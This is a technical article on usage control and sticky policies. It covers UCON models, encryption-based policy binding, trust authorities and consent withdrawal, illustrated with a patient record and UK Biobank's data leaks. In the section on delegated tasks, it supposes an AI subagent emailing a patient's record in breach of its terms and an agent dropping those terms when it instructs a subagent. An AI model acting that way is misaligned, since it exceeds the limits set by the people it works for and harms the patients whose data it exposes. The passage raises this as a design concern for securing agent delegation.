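# Sticky policies and usage control: rules that travel with data and delegated tasks

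## Controlling data after it has been handed over

A sticky policy is a set of machine-readable rules that a sender attaches to data so that the rules apply wherever the data goes. It is one technique within usage control, the part of computer security that deals with what a party does with data during and after access, including on machines the sender does not own. Hospitals need such control over medical records, and publishers need it over e-books. For a long time, security researchers touched on usage control only in passing. Park and Sandhu described their *Towards Usage Control Models* (2002) as the first systematic treatment. They grouped three older subjects under usage control: access control, trust management (authorising strangers on the strength of their credentials) and digital rights management (the copy protection that sellers put on music and films).

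### A patient's record

A hospital sends a copy of a patient's record to a research institute, which later passes it to a research team. The patient has agreed to this on three terms: holders may use the record only for research, they must delete it after three years, and the patient must be told each time someone passes it on. The example is slightly altered from *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011), where the patient restricts who may receive the record. Here the patient restricts what anyone may do with it, which is harder to police.

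In the first transfer, the hospital is the provider, the party that hands something over, and the institute is the recipient. When the institute sends the record on, it becomes a provider itself. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) emphasizes this change of roles. Its example is a mobile phone that gives its location to the network, which forwards it to a company offering a local service. If the phone's owner wants the company to delete the location after use, the network has to demand this when it hands the data over. Similarly, the hospital may have no dealings with the research team, so its terms reach the team only if the institute passes them on.

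A permission allows an action, sometimes under conditions. For example, the institute may analyse the record if the purpose is research. A prohibition forbids an action, such as using the record to set insurance premiums. An obligation requires an action, and the patient's terms contain two, deletion and notification. Real policies often also limit the number of copies or require the data to be kept encrypted.

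Writers on usage control define "obligation" differently. Pretschner and colleagues apply it to every demand on the recipient's future conduct, including bans, while Park and Sandhu's later UCON model reserves it for acts that a system checks before or during use. In their survey *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, Akaichi and Kirrane (2022) object that classifying rules by whether they apply before or after access blurs the difference between what a recipient must do and what it may do. They separate permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and add dispensations, which release someone from an obligation. Their division is more useful for the patient's record because permissions, prohibitions and obligations need different mechanisms.

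### Where access control stops

Access control decides whether a party may obtain a resource, normally once, when the party requests it. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a component that intercepts every relevant action and can block it. Computer scientists usually credit the concept to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force's Electronic Systems Division. A reference monitor must always be running, resist tampering, and be impossible to bypass.

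Larger systems separate deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. Suppose a data manager at the institute asks for the patient's record. The policy enforcement point, a component in the hospital's record system, holds the request and sends the policy decision point the details of who is asking, for which record, and for what stated purpose. The decision point checks these against the hospital's policy and returns a yes or a no. The enforcement point then releases or refuses the record.

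This lets the hospital require that the requester belong to an accredited institute and declare a research purpose. Because the first transfer happens on its own machine, the hospital can also make sending the patient a message a condition of release, which meets the third term for that transfer.

Once a hospital has given an institute a copy of a patient's record, the institute can use it without sending the hospital a request. If an employee of the institute analyzes the record for an insurance company six months later, the program reads a file on a local disk, and the hospital's decision point has nothing to evaluate. The same is true if the institute emails the record to a research team. The patient should be told, but only the people who sent the email are in a position to do so.

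Deletion poses a different problem because an access rule only allows or denies requests, and keeping a file involves no request. Such a rule therefore cannot express a duty to delete a file in three years, let alone enforce it. The hospital could work around this with a scheduled job on its own disks, but it cannot schedule one on the institute's.

Park and Sandhu illustrate the limit with an online bank statement. A customer can do anything with a saved copy, which doesn't concern the bank because its own ledger is safe, but a hospital would be very concerned about copies of its data. For content that itself needs protection, Park and Sandhu describe two arrangements. The provider can keep the data on its own storage and never allow a readable copy to be stored on the recipient's disk, or it can have a reference monitor run on the recipient's machine on its behalf. Rights management for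 music and films uses the second arrangement. This is awkward because, although a decision point can run anywhere with a network connection, including in the hospital, an enforcement point has to run where the action takes place, which here is a computer administered by the institute's own staff.

### What happened at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, has tried both handing out copies and keeping the data on its own systems, and its terms were close to the patient's. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data, stripped of names and other identifiers, to their own machines. Their institutions first signed a three-year agreement that limited the use to an approved project, forbade passing the data on and required deletion at the end. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download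 data, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it, although their agreements have expired. Some of the 700 presumably deleted everything and never replied, but no one outside can tell them apart from those that kept the data.

In 2024 UK Biobank moved new projects to a cloud platform, where researchers work on the data in place, and marked the data files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still export their results, which journals require for publication, but no check on outgoing files ensured that these contained no rows about individual participants. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher alerted UK Biobank to a listing of its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. A search found two more listings. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases somebody had modified participant-level tables and exported them from the platform, and that no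 sale went through. Much of this account relies on the institutions' own reports, which the committee concedes it had little opportunity to verify.

In two of the three instances, the hospital concerned reported that the culprit was not registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account, so ordinary access control failed as well. But stricter login checks would not have helped with the 700 unconfirmed deletions, because approved recipients had obtained that data properly.

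In *A message to our participants* (2026), sent in April, UK Biobank's chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, stressed that researchers get the data only after a rigorous review and a signed contract. He also announced that the institutions had lost their access. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue, 2026) argues that review before access is not enough on its own, and that oversight has to continue in addition for as long as anyone holds the data.

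In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported a staged reopening of UK Biobank, with closer vetting of researchers and institutions and more active monitoring for violations. The oversight committee also wants every file checked before it leaves the platform. UK Biobank estimates that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, and its June timetable listed an automated system for early 2027.

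### Attachment, comprehension, compulsion

Proposals for sticky policies tend to conflate three questions: whether the policy stays attached to the data (attachment), whether the recipient can read and apply it (comprehension), and whether anything makes the recipient obey it (compulsion). A scheme can do well on one of these while failing another.

A policy is easily separated from the data it is attached to. If the hospital puts the patient's terms in a covering letter, the institute can forward the record without the letter. A header inside the file is better, but it is lost when somebody copies the table into a new file. Something like this seems to have happened on UK Biobank's platform, where the original files were marked non-downloadable but an altered version without the mark left the platform. Encryption can tie the policy to the record more firmly if nobody can decrypt the record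 without first presenting the policy.

Whether a recipient can interpret a policy depends partly on the policy's format. Pearson and Casassa Mont note that a simple XML file could record the patient's terms, but the institute's software must be able to process each line. They propose that each organisation publish a list of the policies it can support, so that patients choose from the list and fill in details such as the number of years instead of writing their own terms. Even with an agreed format, people can interpret the words differently. UK Biobank's committee describes researchers who use data for a secondary purpose that may count as legitimate health research in their own country but that the agreement disallows. A program that checks purposes will apply its author's definition of "research".

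Most of the difficulty lies in compelling recipients to follow the policy. The institutions that signed UK Biobank's agreement knew they had to delete the data, but nothing on their machines deleted it for them. Encryption is of limited help. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that decrypting the data breaks its binding to the policy, leaving the recipient with the full record and able to act against the policy. They do claim accountability, since a third party logs the recipient's promises before releasing the key. The hospital can produce that log in a dispute, but the log does not stop the recipient from running the analysis for the insurance company.

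The three questions are separate but not fully independent. A system can compel compliance without attaching rules to the data, as when the hospital keeps the record on its own server and the rules in its own decision point. But compulsion is hardly possible if the machine cannot interpret the rules, because it can then only ignore them or refuse all access. All three questions apply to each technique in the later sections, and a technique that attaches rules well does not necessarily compel anyone to follow them.

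### When the thing handed over is a task

Park and Sandhu included the right to delegate among the rights that usage control should cover, but left it to future research. This gap matters more now that programs delegate work to one another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a database, a web browser or an email account. It may start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. The subagent receives a task object containing instructions, data, credentials and any policy attached to them.

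Suppose the research team asks an agent to find out which patients reacted badly to a drug, and the agent gives a subagent the job of tabulating the records and a login for the team's database. The agent is now a provider and the subagent a recipient, one step further down the chain from the hospital. Attachment is in doubt because the agent writes the subagent's instructions and may shorten or drop the patient's terms. Comprehension looks easier than it does for ordinary software because a language model can read "for research only" without an agreed format, though it may still interpret "research" differently from the patient. Compulsion is lacking because a subagent with a working email account can send the record to anyone, even if its instructions include terms that forbid it.

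Delegating a task adds two complications that sharing a file does not. First, the task object carries authority as well as information. A subagent that logs in with the team's password has whatever access the team has, and the database cannot tell the subagent from the team, just as UK Biobank's platform let in unregistered people who were using a colleague's account. Second, a subagent may finish its work and cease to exist within minutes, so if its copy of the record stays on a disk, somebody else has to be responsible for deleting it in three years.

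## The UCON model: decisions that continue during use

Park and Sandhu first proposed UCON, their usage control model, in 2002. That version added new tests to the access decision, but the system still made the decision before use began. In their 2004 paper, *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, the system can keep deciding throughout the use and can stop it. ABC stands for authorizations, obligations and conditions, the three kinds of test a decision can include.

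### Parts of a usage decision

In UCON, a subject asks to exercise a right, such as reading or querying, on an object, such as a patient's record. Subjects and objects have attributes, such as a researcher's role and employer, or a record's sensitivity level and the number of times anyone has opened it. Older models assume a table of the rights each subject holds over each object, whether or not the subject is using them. In UCON, the system instead works out whether a right exists when the subject tries to exercise it.

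Authorizations compare the attributes of the subject and the object against the requested right. Conditions concern the environment or the system, such as the time of day, location or system load. Obligations are actions that someone must perform before or during use, such as accepting a licence agreement or keeping an advertisement open on the screen. The person who must perform the action need not be the one making the request. In one of Park and Sandhu's hospital examples, a doctor may operate only if the patient has agreed to a consent form.

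This sense of "obligation" is narrow and reverses their original one. In 2002, an obligation was something a subject had to do after obtaining or exercising a right, and the system checked in advance only that the subject had agreed to do it. In the 2004 models, every obligation is an act that the system can verify while it can still withhold access. The two senses are easy to mix up. Akaichi and Kirrane illustrate UCON's obligations with a requirement that a company delete downloaded data within ten days, which the 2004 models cannot express.

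The three kinds of test also overlap. Park and Sandhu write the rule that a junior doctor may operate only when a senior doctor is present in three ways: as a condition on the duty roster, as an obligation on the senior doctor to confirm, and as an authorization that reads the on-duty seniors from the junior's attributes. They did not want strict boundaries between the categories. That suits a designer working alone, but two organisations can encode the same policy differently, which is awkward when one has to process the other's rules.

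### Continuity and mutability

Continuity means that the system repeats its tests during use and revokes access if one fails. Mutability means that the use itself changes attributes. For example, buying an e-book lowers the reader's credit, and opening a file raises the file's access count. In UCON, an attribute is "immutable" if only an administrator can change it, no matter how often they do.

Mutability lets a decision depend on earlier use. For example, a consultant who has read one bank's files can lose the right to read a competitor's. Together with continuity, mutability also lets the system end one person's use because of another's. Park and Sandhu describe a licence for ten simultaneous users under which the system admits an eleventh and cuts off whoever started earliest.

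### The authorization formula

For the simplest case, an authorization before use with no change of attributes, Park and Sandhu write:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the subject, o the object and r the right. ATT(s) and ATT(o) are the attributes of s and o, and preA is a test that returns true or false. The arrow means "implies", so if s may exercise r on o, the test has returned true. Passing the test is therefore necessary for access but does not guarantee it.

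The direction of the arrow is deliberate, because it leaves room for other rules. If the hospital requires researchers to belong to an accredited institute, and later decides that they must also have accepted its terms, it can add a second formula, and researchers then have to meet both. If accreditation were sufficient, every accredited researcher would have to get access, and the hospital could not add the new requirement without rewriting the old rule. Park and Sandhu point to the same pattern in the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, where a reader of classified information needs both the right clearance and permission from an ordinary access list. Because formulas of this kind only limit what a system may grant, a system that refuses every request satisfies all of them.

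In the model for decisions during use, any subject may start, and the only rule concerns stopping:

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here onA is the test the system repeats during use, and ¬ means "not". The arrow now points left, so a failed test is enough to end the use, whatever other rules allow.

### Sixteen basic models

Park and Sandhu sort their models by the kind of test, whether it runs before or during use, and when attributes change.

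| Test | No update (0) | Update before use (1) | Update during use (2) | Update after use (3) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization before use (preA) | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Authorization during use (onA) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Obligation before use (preB) | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Obligation during use (onB) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Condition before use (preC) | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
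| Condition during use (onC) | yes | no | no | no | 1 |

Authorizations and obligations yield seven models each, and conditions yield two. Conditions allow no updates because, by definition, evaluating the time or the system load does not change anyone's attributes. Authorizations and obligations each omit the model in which the system decides only before the use but updates attributes during it. Such an update would not be useful during the use because it can affect only later requests, so it may as well wait until the end.

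That argument holds only if no other use is under way at the same time. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control* (2005), by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce, Sandhu and Park, restores both missing models because an update during one use can affect another already under way.

### Music by the hour

Alice belongs to a digital music library and pays $1 for each hour she listens. The library needs one test and one update:

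allowed(s, o, play) ⇒ member(s) ≠ ∅

postUpdate: expense(s) = expense(s) + value(o, play) × usageT(s)

To pass the test, Alice needs only a membership number. When she stops listening, the library adds one sixtieth of a dollar to her account for each minute she listened. Ninety minutes add $1.50, raising her account from $4.00 to $5.50. In the grid's notation this is preA3, an authorization before use with an update afterwards.

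The library can wait until the end to update Alice's running total because the total doesn't affect whether she may keep listening. If she had paid in advance, the library would have to lower her credit as the music played and stop the music when the credit reached zero, which requires an ongoing authorization with ongoing updates (onA2). Park and Sandhu class paying her monthly bill as a "global obligation", which can affect only later requests, and leave it out of the core models.

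### Consent withdrawn during a query

Suppose a research team runs a long query on the hospital's own platform, and each record has an attribute, consent, which the hospital sets to yes or no. Two rules cover the start of the query and the rest of its life:

allowed(s, o, query) ⇒ consent(o) = yes

stopped(s, o, query) ⇐ consent(o) ≠ yes

The query starts at 10:00. At 10:20 the patient withdraws consent and the hospital changes the attribute to no. At the next check the ongoing test fails, and the enforcement point ends the query's access to the record. This case combines preA0 with onA0. It has continuity without mutability, because nothing the researchers do changes the attribute. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an employee works on a short project and the system keeps checking the employee's digital certificate against a list of revoked ones.

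UCON leaves it to whoever builds the system to decide how often checks run and what counts as an "object", and both choices affect what happens when a patient withdraws consent. If checks run every five minutes, the query may go on reading the record until almost 10:25. If the object is the whole table, one patient's withdrawal halts the entire query, but if it is a single record, the query can continue without that patient. In either case, whatever the query had computed by 10:20 still reflects the patient's data, because revocation doesn't undo earlier use. Park and Sandhu say that objects created through use, such as a log of what Alice played, need controls of their own, but no formula in the core models carries a restriction over from a record to a result.

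### What the model leaves out

Park and Sandhu deliberately leave out delegation, administration, duties that no request triggers, and the design of a monitor on the recipient's machine. An operator who runs everything on one server can fill most of these gaps with local arrangements, but those arrangements stop applying once the record moves to another organisation.

They describe delegation only in outline, without formulas. A consumer who passes an object on takes over the provider's role, within any limits the earlier provider sets. If the consumer instead hands over a copy on the original provider's behalf, the original provider keeps control. For the patient's record, this difference determines whether the research team answers to the institute or to the hospital. UCON's formulas do not specify which case applies, and none of them prevents the institute from granting the team more rights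 than the institute itself received.

Administration covers who writes the rules and who sets the immutable attributes, including consent. Park and Sandhu discuss PCASSO, a medical record system from the University of California, San Diego, and the contractor SAIC. In PCASSO, the primary care provider alone decided about use and disclosure. Patients could review the access log but had no say in these decisions. Park and Sandhu thought patients should have the right to consent, but their core models would work equally well with PCASSO's arrangement.

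After a transfer, withdrawing consent also raises a technical problem, because the patient tells the hospital but the institute's monitor must receive the update. Park and Sandhu acknowledge that attributes require a trusted and timely source, but they leave its design open. A monitor that uses yesterday's consent list can apply the formulas correctly and still let a query run a day too long.

UCON's core models leave out duties because every decision in them is tied to a request. Like access control, UCON therefore cannot express the patient's three-year deletion rule. A provider could refuse later requests from an institute that failed to delete the data, but this would not affect an institute that already had all the data it wanted.

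The rest of the model depends on the missing monitor, because use can be stopped on the recipient's machine only if something there enforces the decision. Park and Sandhu say that control on the recipient's side needs trusted hardware and software, but they don't elaborate. The two consent rules therefore work on the hospital's platform but have no effect on a copy on the institute's disk unless someone supplies the monitor.

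### The temporal-logic version

The 2004 formulas are loose about time. Zhang and colleagues restated them in an extension of Leslie Lamport's temporal logic of actions, a notation for how a system may move from one state to the next. In their version a use begins in the state "initial" and moves to "requesting" when the subject asks. The system then either denies the request or permits it, which puts the use in the state "accessing". From there it passes to "end" if the subject finishes, or to "revoked" if the system intervenes. The simplest authorization rule becomes:

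permitaccess(s, o, r) → ◆(tryaccess(s, o, r) ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pᵢ)

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier moment", ∧ means "and", and each p is a test on attributes. The system may grant access only if every test held when the subject made the request. Zhang and colleagues also considered testing at the moment of the grant, or throughout the interval between request and grant, but chose the moment of the request because it was the least restrictive option. This choice also lets a reader with $10 of credit buy a $10 book. A test at the grant would fail because the system would already have deducted the price, leaving no credit.

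For the patient, that choice leaves a gap. If consent ends after the request and before the grant, the rule still lets the query start. The ongoing rule closes the gap:

□(consent(o) ≠ yes ∧ state(s, o, query) = accessing → revokeaccess(s, o, query))

Here □ means "always". Whenever the query is running without consent, the system revokes it, so a query that starts without consent ends immediately.

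Zhang and colleagues reduce all such policies to eight templates, two for decisions and six for updates, and prove two theorems about them. Completeness means that the templates can express every policy in the 2004 model, which they call trivially true because of how they built the templates. Soundness, as they define it, means that at least one system can satisfy any set of rules that uses each template at most once. This shows only that the rules do not contradict one another, a weaker property than the name suggests. Neither theorem shows that a policy keeps the wrong people out. They left open the safety problem, which is whether a subject could ever acquire a given right after some series of permitted uses and updates. Later research solved it only for restricted versions of UCON, according to the review in Grompanopoulos, Gouglidis and Mavridou's *Specifying and Verifying Usage Control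 Models and Policies in TLA+* (2021).

### Concurrent uses and UCON+

The 2005 rules describe one use at a time and assume that every update happens instantly. Mutability makes both assumptions risky. Suppose nine people are active under the licence for ten simultaneous users, and two more requests arrive together. If the system handles them in parallel, each handler may read a count of nine and write back ten. Eleven people would then be using the object, but the system would cut nobody off because the recorded count is ten.

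Grompanopoulos and colleagues designed their own model, UseCON, for parallel uses. It records each use as an item with its own state, so a decision can consider every other use, past or current. They ran it through a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, and the checker found the faults they had planted in sample policies. The tradeoff is that UseCON keeps authorizations as its only kind of test and does not automatically update the attributes of subjects and objects.

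UCON is difficult to specify even without the proofs. In *Specifying a Usage Control System*, Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider the XACML standard precise enough to define how ordinary attribute-based policies should behave, but find that continuous control, obligations and concurrency make UCON much harder to specify precisely. They specify UCON+, an extension of UCON, in Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the outcomes that a set of rules permits.

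Hariri's thesis, *Extensible Model and Policy Engine for Usage Control and Policy-Based Governance* (2024), makes the fullest case for UCON+. UCON fixes three phases, before, during and after use, and monitors only during use. It can revoke access but cannot suspend it, for example while a user restores a lowered trust score. It also cannot vet attribute values from parties the system has no reason to trust. UCON+ lets designers define their own phases and write policies for moving between them and for accepting or correcting attribute values. For a data hub that stores personal data, Hariri defines the phases as collection, retention, processing and destruction, following European data protection law. This makes deletion a phase, which it is not in UCON, but the policy engine can govern only data that remains within its reach.

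Hariri attributes the many competing variants of UCON to its widespread adoption. UCON is widely adopted in research, but *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) reports little adoption in industry and gives the lack of a standard policy language and implementation as the reason. Two organisations that both support "UCON" may therefore be unable to process each other's policies.

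*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adapts UCON's repeated checks to AI agents. The checks determine how much freedom to act an agent should still have, given the current evidence about it, rather than whether one use of one resource may continue. An agent that may use dozens of resources in an hour could then lose some of its freedom without losing all of it.

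## Sticky policies: attaching rules to data

Before a monitor on the institute's machine can apply UCON's formulas, it must find the rules that belong to the patient's record. Researchers have attached rules to data in two ways. An organisation can keep a file that links each record to the policy its subject agreed to, which works as long as the organisation's own software checks the file. Or the sender can encrypt the record so that a recipient can open it only after presenting the policy to a third party. IBM researchers described a system of the first kind in 2002, and Hewlett-Packard researchers proposed the second in 2003.

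### IBM's consent forms

Many companies make privacy promises without knowing where they store personal data or what each customer has agreed to. *Privacy-enabled Services for Enterprises* (Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner, 2002) addressed this with the Platform for Enterprise Privacy Practices (E-P3P). A customer who fills in a form also chooses among the options the company offers, such as whether to receive advertising. The platform stores the customer's answers together with the type of each field ("address data", "medical record"), the customer's choices and the applicable policy. Karjoth and colleagues called this the sticky policy paradigm. They wanted all of this to stay together when the data moved to another company, although the platform enforces policies only within a single company.

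Suppose the hospital runs E-P3P, and an employee starts a program that prints fundraising letters to former patients. Ordinary access control first checks that the employee may run the program. When the program requests addresses, a resource monitor in front of the database (the enforcement point) holds the request while an "authorization director" (the decision point) evaluates it. The director uses a table to translate the program's task into an operation and a purpose, here "read" for "marketing". It then looks up the form associated with each record and allows or refuses access according to that patient's choices.

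If the policy includes a duty, another table translates it into an action a local system can perform. On a mailing list, for example, "delete" may become "unsubscribe". The platform schedules the action, and the resource monitor tracks pending duties. E-P3P can therefore handle the deletion duties that UCON's core models omit, provided the data stays in the company's systems.

However, the purpose comes from the program, not the person using it. If a clerk opens an address for customer service and copies it onto a marketing list by hand, the director records a legitimate read. In a second paper on the platform that year, the same three researchers claimed only that the platform prevents systematic violations within the system. A mass mailing that ignores patients' choices would count as systematic, unlike the clerk's copying. The attachment is also weak because it is an entry in a database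 that the company controls, and anyone who exports the address table without the forms leaves the policies behind. Pearson and Casassa Mont credit the IBM group with the original idea but point out that it came with no method for binding a policy strongly to data.

### The Hewlett-Packard protocol

Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall (2003), in *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information*, proposed using encryption to bind policies to data, and called the resulting enforcement "strong but not impregnable". Pearson and Casassa Mont's 2011 version uses ordinary public-key cryptography. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which only it can use to decrypt those messages and sign its own. A trust authority, which is a third party such as a consumer organisation, checks the policy, releases the decryption key to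 the recipient and logs the release.

With the hospital (H) as sender, the institute (I) as recipient and the trust authority (TA), the exchange has five steps:

1. The hospital writes the policy and generates a random key K for the record.
2. The hospital sends the institute: Policy, Enc(PubTA, K ∥ h(Policy)), Sig(PrivH, Enc(PubTA, K ∥ h(Policy))), Enc(K, Record).
3. The institute forwards everything except the encrypted record to the authority.
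4. The authority checks the policy and may demand signed statements from the institute.
5. If satisfied, the authority sends the institute: Enc(PubI, K ∥ h(Policy)).

Enc(k, x) means x encrypted under the key k, Sig(k, x) means a signature on x, and ∥ joins two pieces of text. The hash function h turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one word of the policy changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly write a different policy with the same fingerprint.

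| Part of the exchange | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Record encrypted under K | The institute, or a thief who copies the file, reading the record before the authority releases K |
| K encrypted for the authority | The institute extracting K by itself and bypassing the checks |
| Hash of the policy next to K | The institute presenting a laxer policy than the hospital wrote |
| Hospital's signature | A stranger issuing a policy in the hospital's name |
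| K encrypted for the institute in step 5 | An eavesdropper picking up K on its way back |

If the institute changes "research only" to "any purpose", the authority computes the fingerprint of the altered policy, finds that it differs from the one next to K, and refuses. The institute cannot build a matching package because it does not yet know K. An attacker can still make the authority refuse honest recipients by garbling the policy.

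*Policy-Based Data Management* (Pearson, Reed and colleagues, 2014), a Hewlett-Packard patent application filed in 2011, gives a more detailed version. In one variant, the sender also puts its own name inside the encrypted package, which presumably stops someone from replacing the hospital's signature with their own.

The two accounts differ on whether the authority can read the record. In the 2011 article it can decrypt the data, whereas in the patent application it learns K but never receives the encrypted record. It could still read the record if somebody gave it the file, so the application lets the sender run the authority. The application also lets the recipient's own computers host the authority's functions, which would leave the institute to enforce the rules on itself.

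### The patient's three terms

The hospital can encrypt the patient's test results under one key and the name and address under another, each with its own policy. The research team may then receive the results without learning whose they are. Both policies contain the patient's terms on research use, deletion and notification.

The institute signs a statement that it will meet every condition and sends it to the authority with the package. The authority can reject the statement and ask for more. It can also check some things itself, such as whether the institute is on a blacklist and whether its hardware and software meet the policy's requirements. It records who asked, for which data, and what information satisfied or failed each condition, even when it refuses the request. If the authority is satisfied, it then releases K.

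For a "research only" rule, the authority relies mostly on the signed statement. The authority can confirm that the institute is accredited, but it cannot check in advance what analyses the staff will run.

The authority can notify the patient itself before it releases a key. This also works if the institute forwards the original package unopened, because the research team must then apply to the authority under the hospital's terms. But the protocol also lets the institute open the record, add terms and repackage it under a new key. Pearson and Casassa Mont intend the new policy to include all the old constraints, but no step in the protocol checks that it does. The institute signs the new package as its sender, and since it already has a readable record, it could instead loosen the terms or email the file without any.

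Deletion is the hardest rule to enforce. If the policy includes an expiry date, the authority can refuse to release K in the fourth year, so a recipient that has not yet opened the record cannot open it. But an institute that obtained K in the first year still has both the key and the record.

### Policies as encryption keys

Hewlett-Packard's 2003 scheme used identity-based encryption, in which any string can serve as a public key, including the full text of a policy. Only an authority with a master secret can compute the matching private key, and it need not do so until someone requests the key. The hospital encrypts the record using the patient's policy as the public key. The institute later shows the policy to the authority, which checks that the conditions are met and computes the private key. If the institute has altered a word of the policy, the authority computes the key for a different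 string, and that key does not decrypt the record. The scheme therefore needs no separate hash of the policy next to K.

*Embedded Document Security Using Sticky Policies and Identity Based Encryption* (Spyra, 2019) presents a prototype that derives the public key from a policy written in XACML, a standard policy language. Two records encrypted under identical policy text have the same private key, so the designer has to add something unique, such as a record number. Another problem is that the authority that issues keys can compute every private key. *Escrow-Free Encryption Supporting Cryptographic Workflow* (Al-Riyami, Malone-Lee and Smart, 2004) presents an alternative in which the recipient still has to satisfy the sender's policy, but the authorities issuing keys cannot decrypt the message.

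Because the authority can compute the private key later, this kind of encryption suits rules about when access may begin. *The HP Time Vault Service* describes how Hewlett-Packard's researchers used it to keep documents confidential until a set date. The method cannot enforce the patient's deletion rule, which governs when access must end, because the authority cannot take back a key that the institute already holds.

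Juels and Szydlo (2004), in *Attribute-Based Encryption*, removed the need to contact an authority at the time of access. In schemes of this kind, recipients obtain keys in advance for attributes such as "accredited institute" or "ethics approval". The hospital encrypts the record under a formula, for example:

(accredited institute AND ethics approval) OR treating doctor

Anyone whose keys satisfy the formula can open the record, even offline. Juels and Szydlo's formulas are monotone, meaning they can combine attributes with "and" and "or" but cannot contain "not". The hospital can require accreditation, but it can't admit everyone except insurers, because an insurer could leave out the attribute that identifies it as one.

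Offline access leaves the patient less protected, because no authority collects a promise, sends the notification, logs the release or refuses a key after the patient has withdrawn consent. A hospital that cares about these functions would do better to keep the authority and accept that recipients sometimes have to wait for it.

### More than one authority

A single trust authority can block everyone when it goes offline, and it can release keys improperly if someone corrupts it. Pearson and colleagues' patent application offers a remedy for each problem, but each remedy makes the other problem worse. The hospital can encrypt K separately for several authorities, so that the institute can use whichever is available, but the patient then depends on the least careful of them. Or the hospital can split K into shares that the institute must collect from all the authorities, but then one outage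 blocks access.

Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979, allows a compromise. Suppose K is 7 and the hospital wants any two of three authorities to be able to release it. It picks a line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each authority one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, and with it the 7. A single point is compatible with every possible value of K. (Real systems do this with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so that one share gives away nothing at all.)

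Recipients may have their own reasons to distrust an authority, since they must show it their credentials. *PAES* (Scalavino, Gowadia and Lupu, 2009) gives them some choice of authority. In its example, a fictional hospital's first policy shares trial patients' records with the stem-cell biochemists of a research centre. Under a second policy, either Bob, a friend the patient trusts, or any stem-cell facility in the top ten of a US News ranking may check that someone is such a biochemist. Under a third, either the hospital or a recognised funder of medical research may vouch for the facility. The European Union's research commission decides which funders count as recognised.

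The encryption follows the same chain. A key k₀ locks the record, k₁ locks k₀, k₂ locks k₁, and the commission's public key locks k₂. Bob and the hospital also have direct access to the keys for their own levels. A biochemist who would rather not deal with Bob applies to a facility, which applies to a funder, which applies to the commission. The keys then come back along the chain until the facility can give the biochemist k₀. Each party shows its credentials only to the next one. The drawback is that the search for acceptable evaluators can take on the order of nˡ messages, with n candidates at each of l levels, and may still fail for a qualified biochemist.

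*Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) presents SPEAR-Q, a system that distributes the access decision across three, five or seven nodes. Each node evaluates the policy using its own information about context, consent and the user's risk score, then signs its answer. The data provider releases the record only if a strict majority of all the nodes approve the request.

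Nazir and colleagues tested this on separate machines with requests built around hospital data. In the seven-node tests, up to three compromised nodes sent correctly signed false approvals, and the system denied access every time. The counting rule guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the rule. Four compromised nodes could approve any request. Average response time was about 20 milliseconds with three nodes and one request at a time, and about 1.7 seconds with seven nodes and 100 simultaneous requests. Nazir and colleagues did not run a centralised version for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the delay comes from distributing the decision.

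They also assume that the component that counts the votes and the one that holds the data are both honest. An attacker therefore has fewer parties to corrupt than the number of nodes suggests. In SPEAR-Q, a gateway looks up the policy when a request arrives, which is closer to IBM's record-keeping than to Hewlett-Packard's sealed packages.

### EnCoRe and the withdrawal of consent

A signature on a sticky policy proves what the patient agreed to when the hospital sent the record, and it remains valid even if she later changes her mind. EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation), a British project with academic and industrial partners, tried to pass changes in consent on to recipients. Pearson and Casassa Mont describe its main parts. A data registry records where each person's data is, who has received it and under which policy. An "external workflow manager" intercepts transfers to other organisations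 and attaches the sticky policies.

To withdraw consent, the patient edits her preferences on the same web page where she first set them. The hospital's system updates its own rules, finds the institute in the registry and sends it the change in the next batch. If the institute also runs EnCoRe, its software translates the new preferences into local access rules and duties, then repeats the process for the research team. This is one answer to Park and Sandhu's open question of how a changed attribute reaches a distant monitor. Updates travel in batches, so they aren't immediate, and they reach only copies recorded in the registries. If someone at the institute emailed the record to a colleague without going through the workflow manager, the change won't reach that copy.

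Many recipients would not have EnCoRe's software. In those cases, the workflow manager estimated how well the recipient could protect the data and decided how much to release for the stated purpose. It could remove details or send only statistics, following criteria that the administrators had set. A research team without the software might get the number of bad reactions in each age group instead of the patients' records. This is a sensible response to weak enforcement because it reduces what a recipient could misuse, but it doesn't help researchers who need individual records.

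By 2011, the project had built the core mechanisms and a public-key implementation. Pearson and Casassa Mont listed a case study with a customer as the next step.

### After decryption

Pearson and colleagues open their patent application by saying that checking a recipient against the policy before access ensures compliance, which is true only for conditions about the moment of access, such as accreditation. Decryption ends the binding between policy and data, so the check can establish only that the recipient promised to comply with rules about later conduct.

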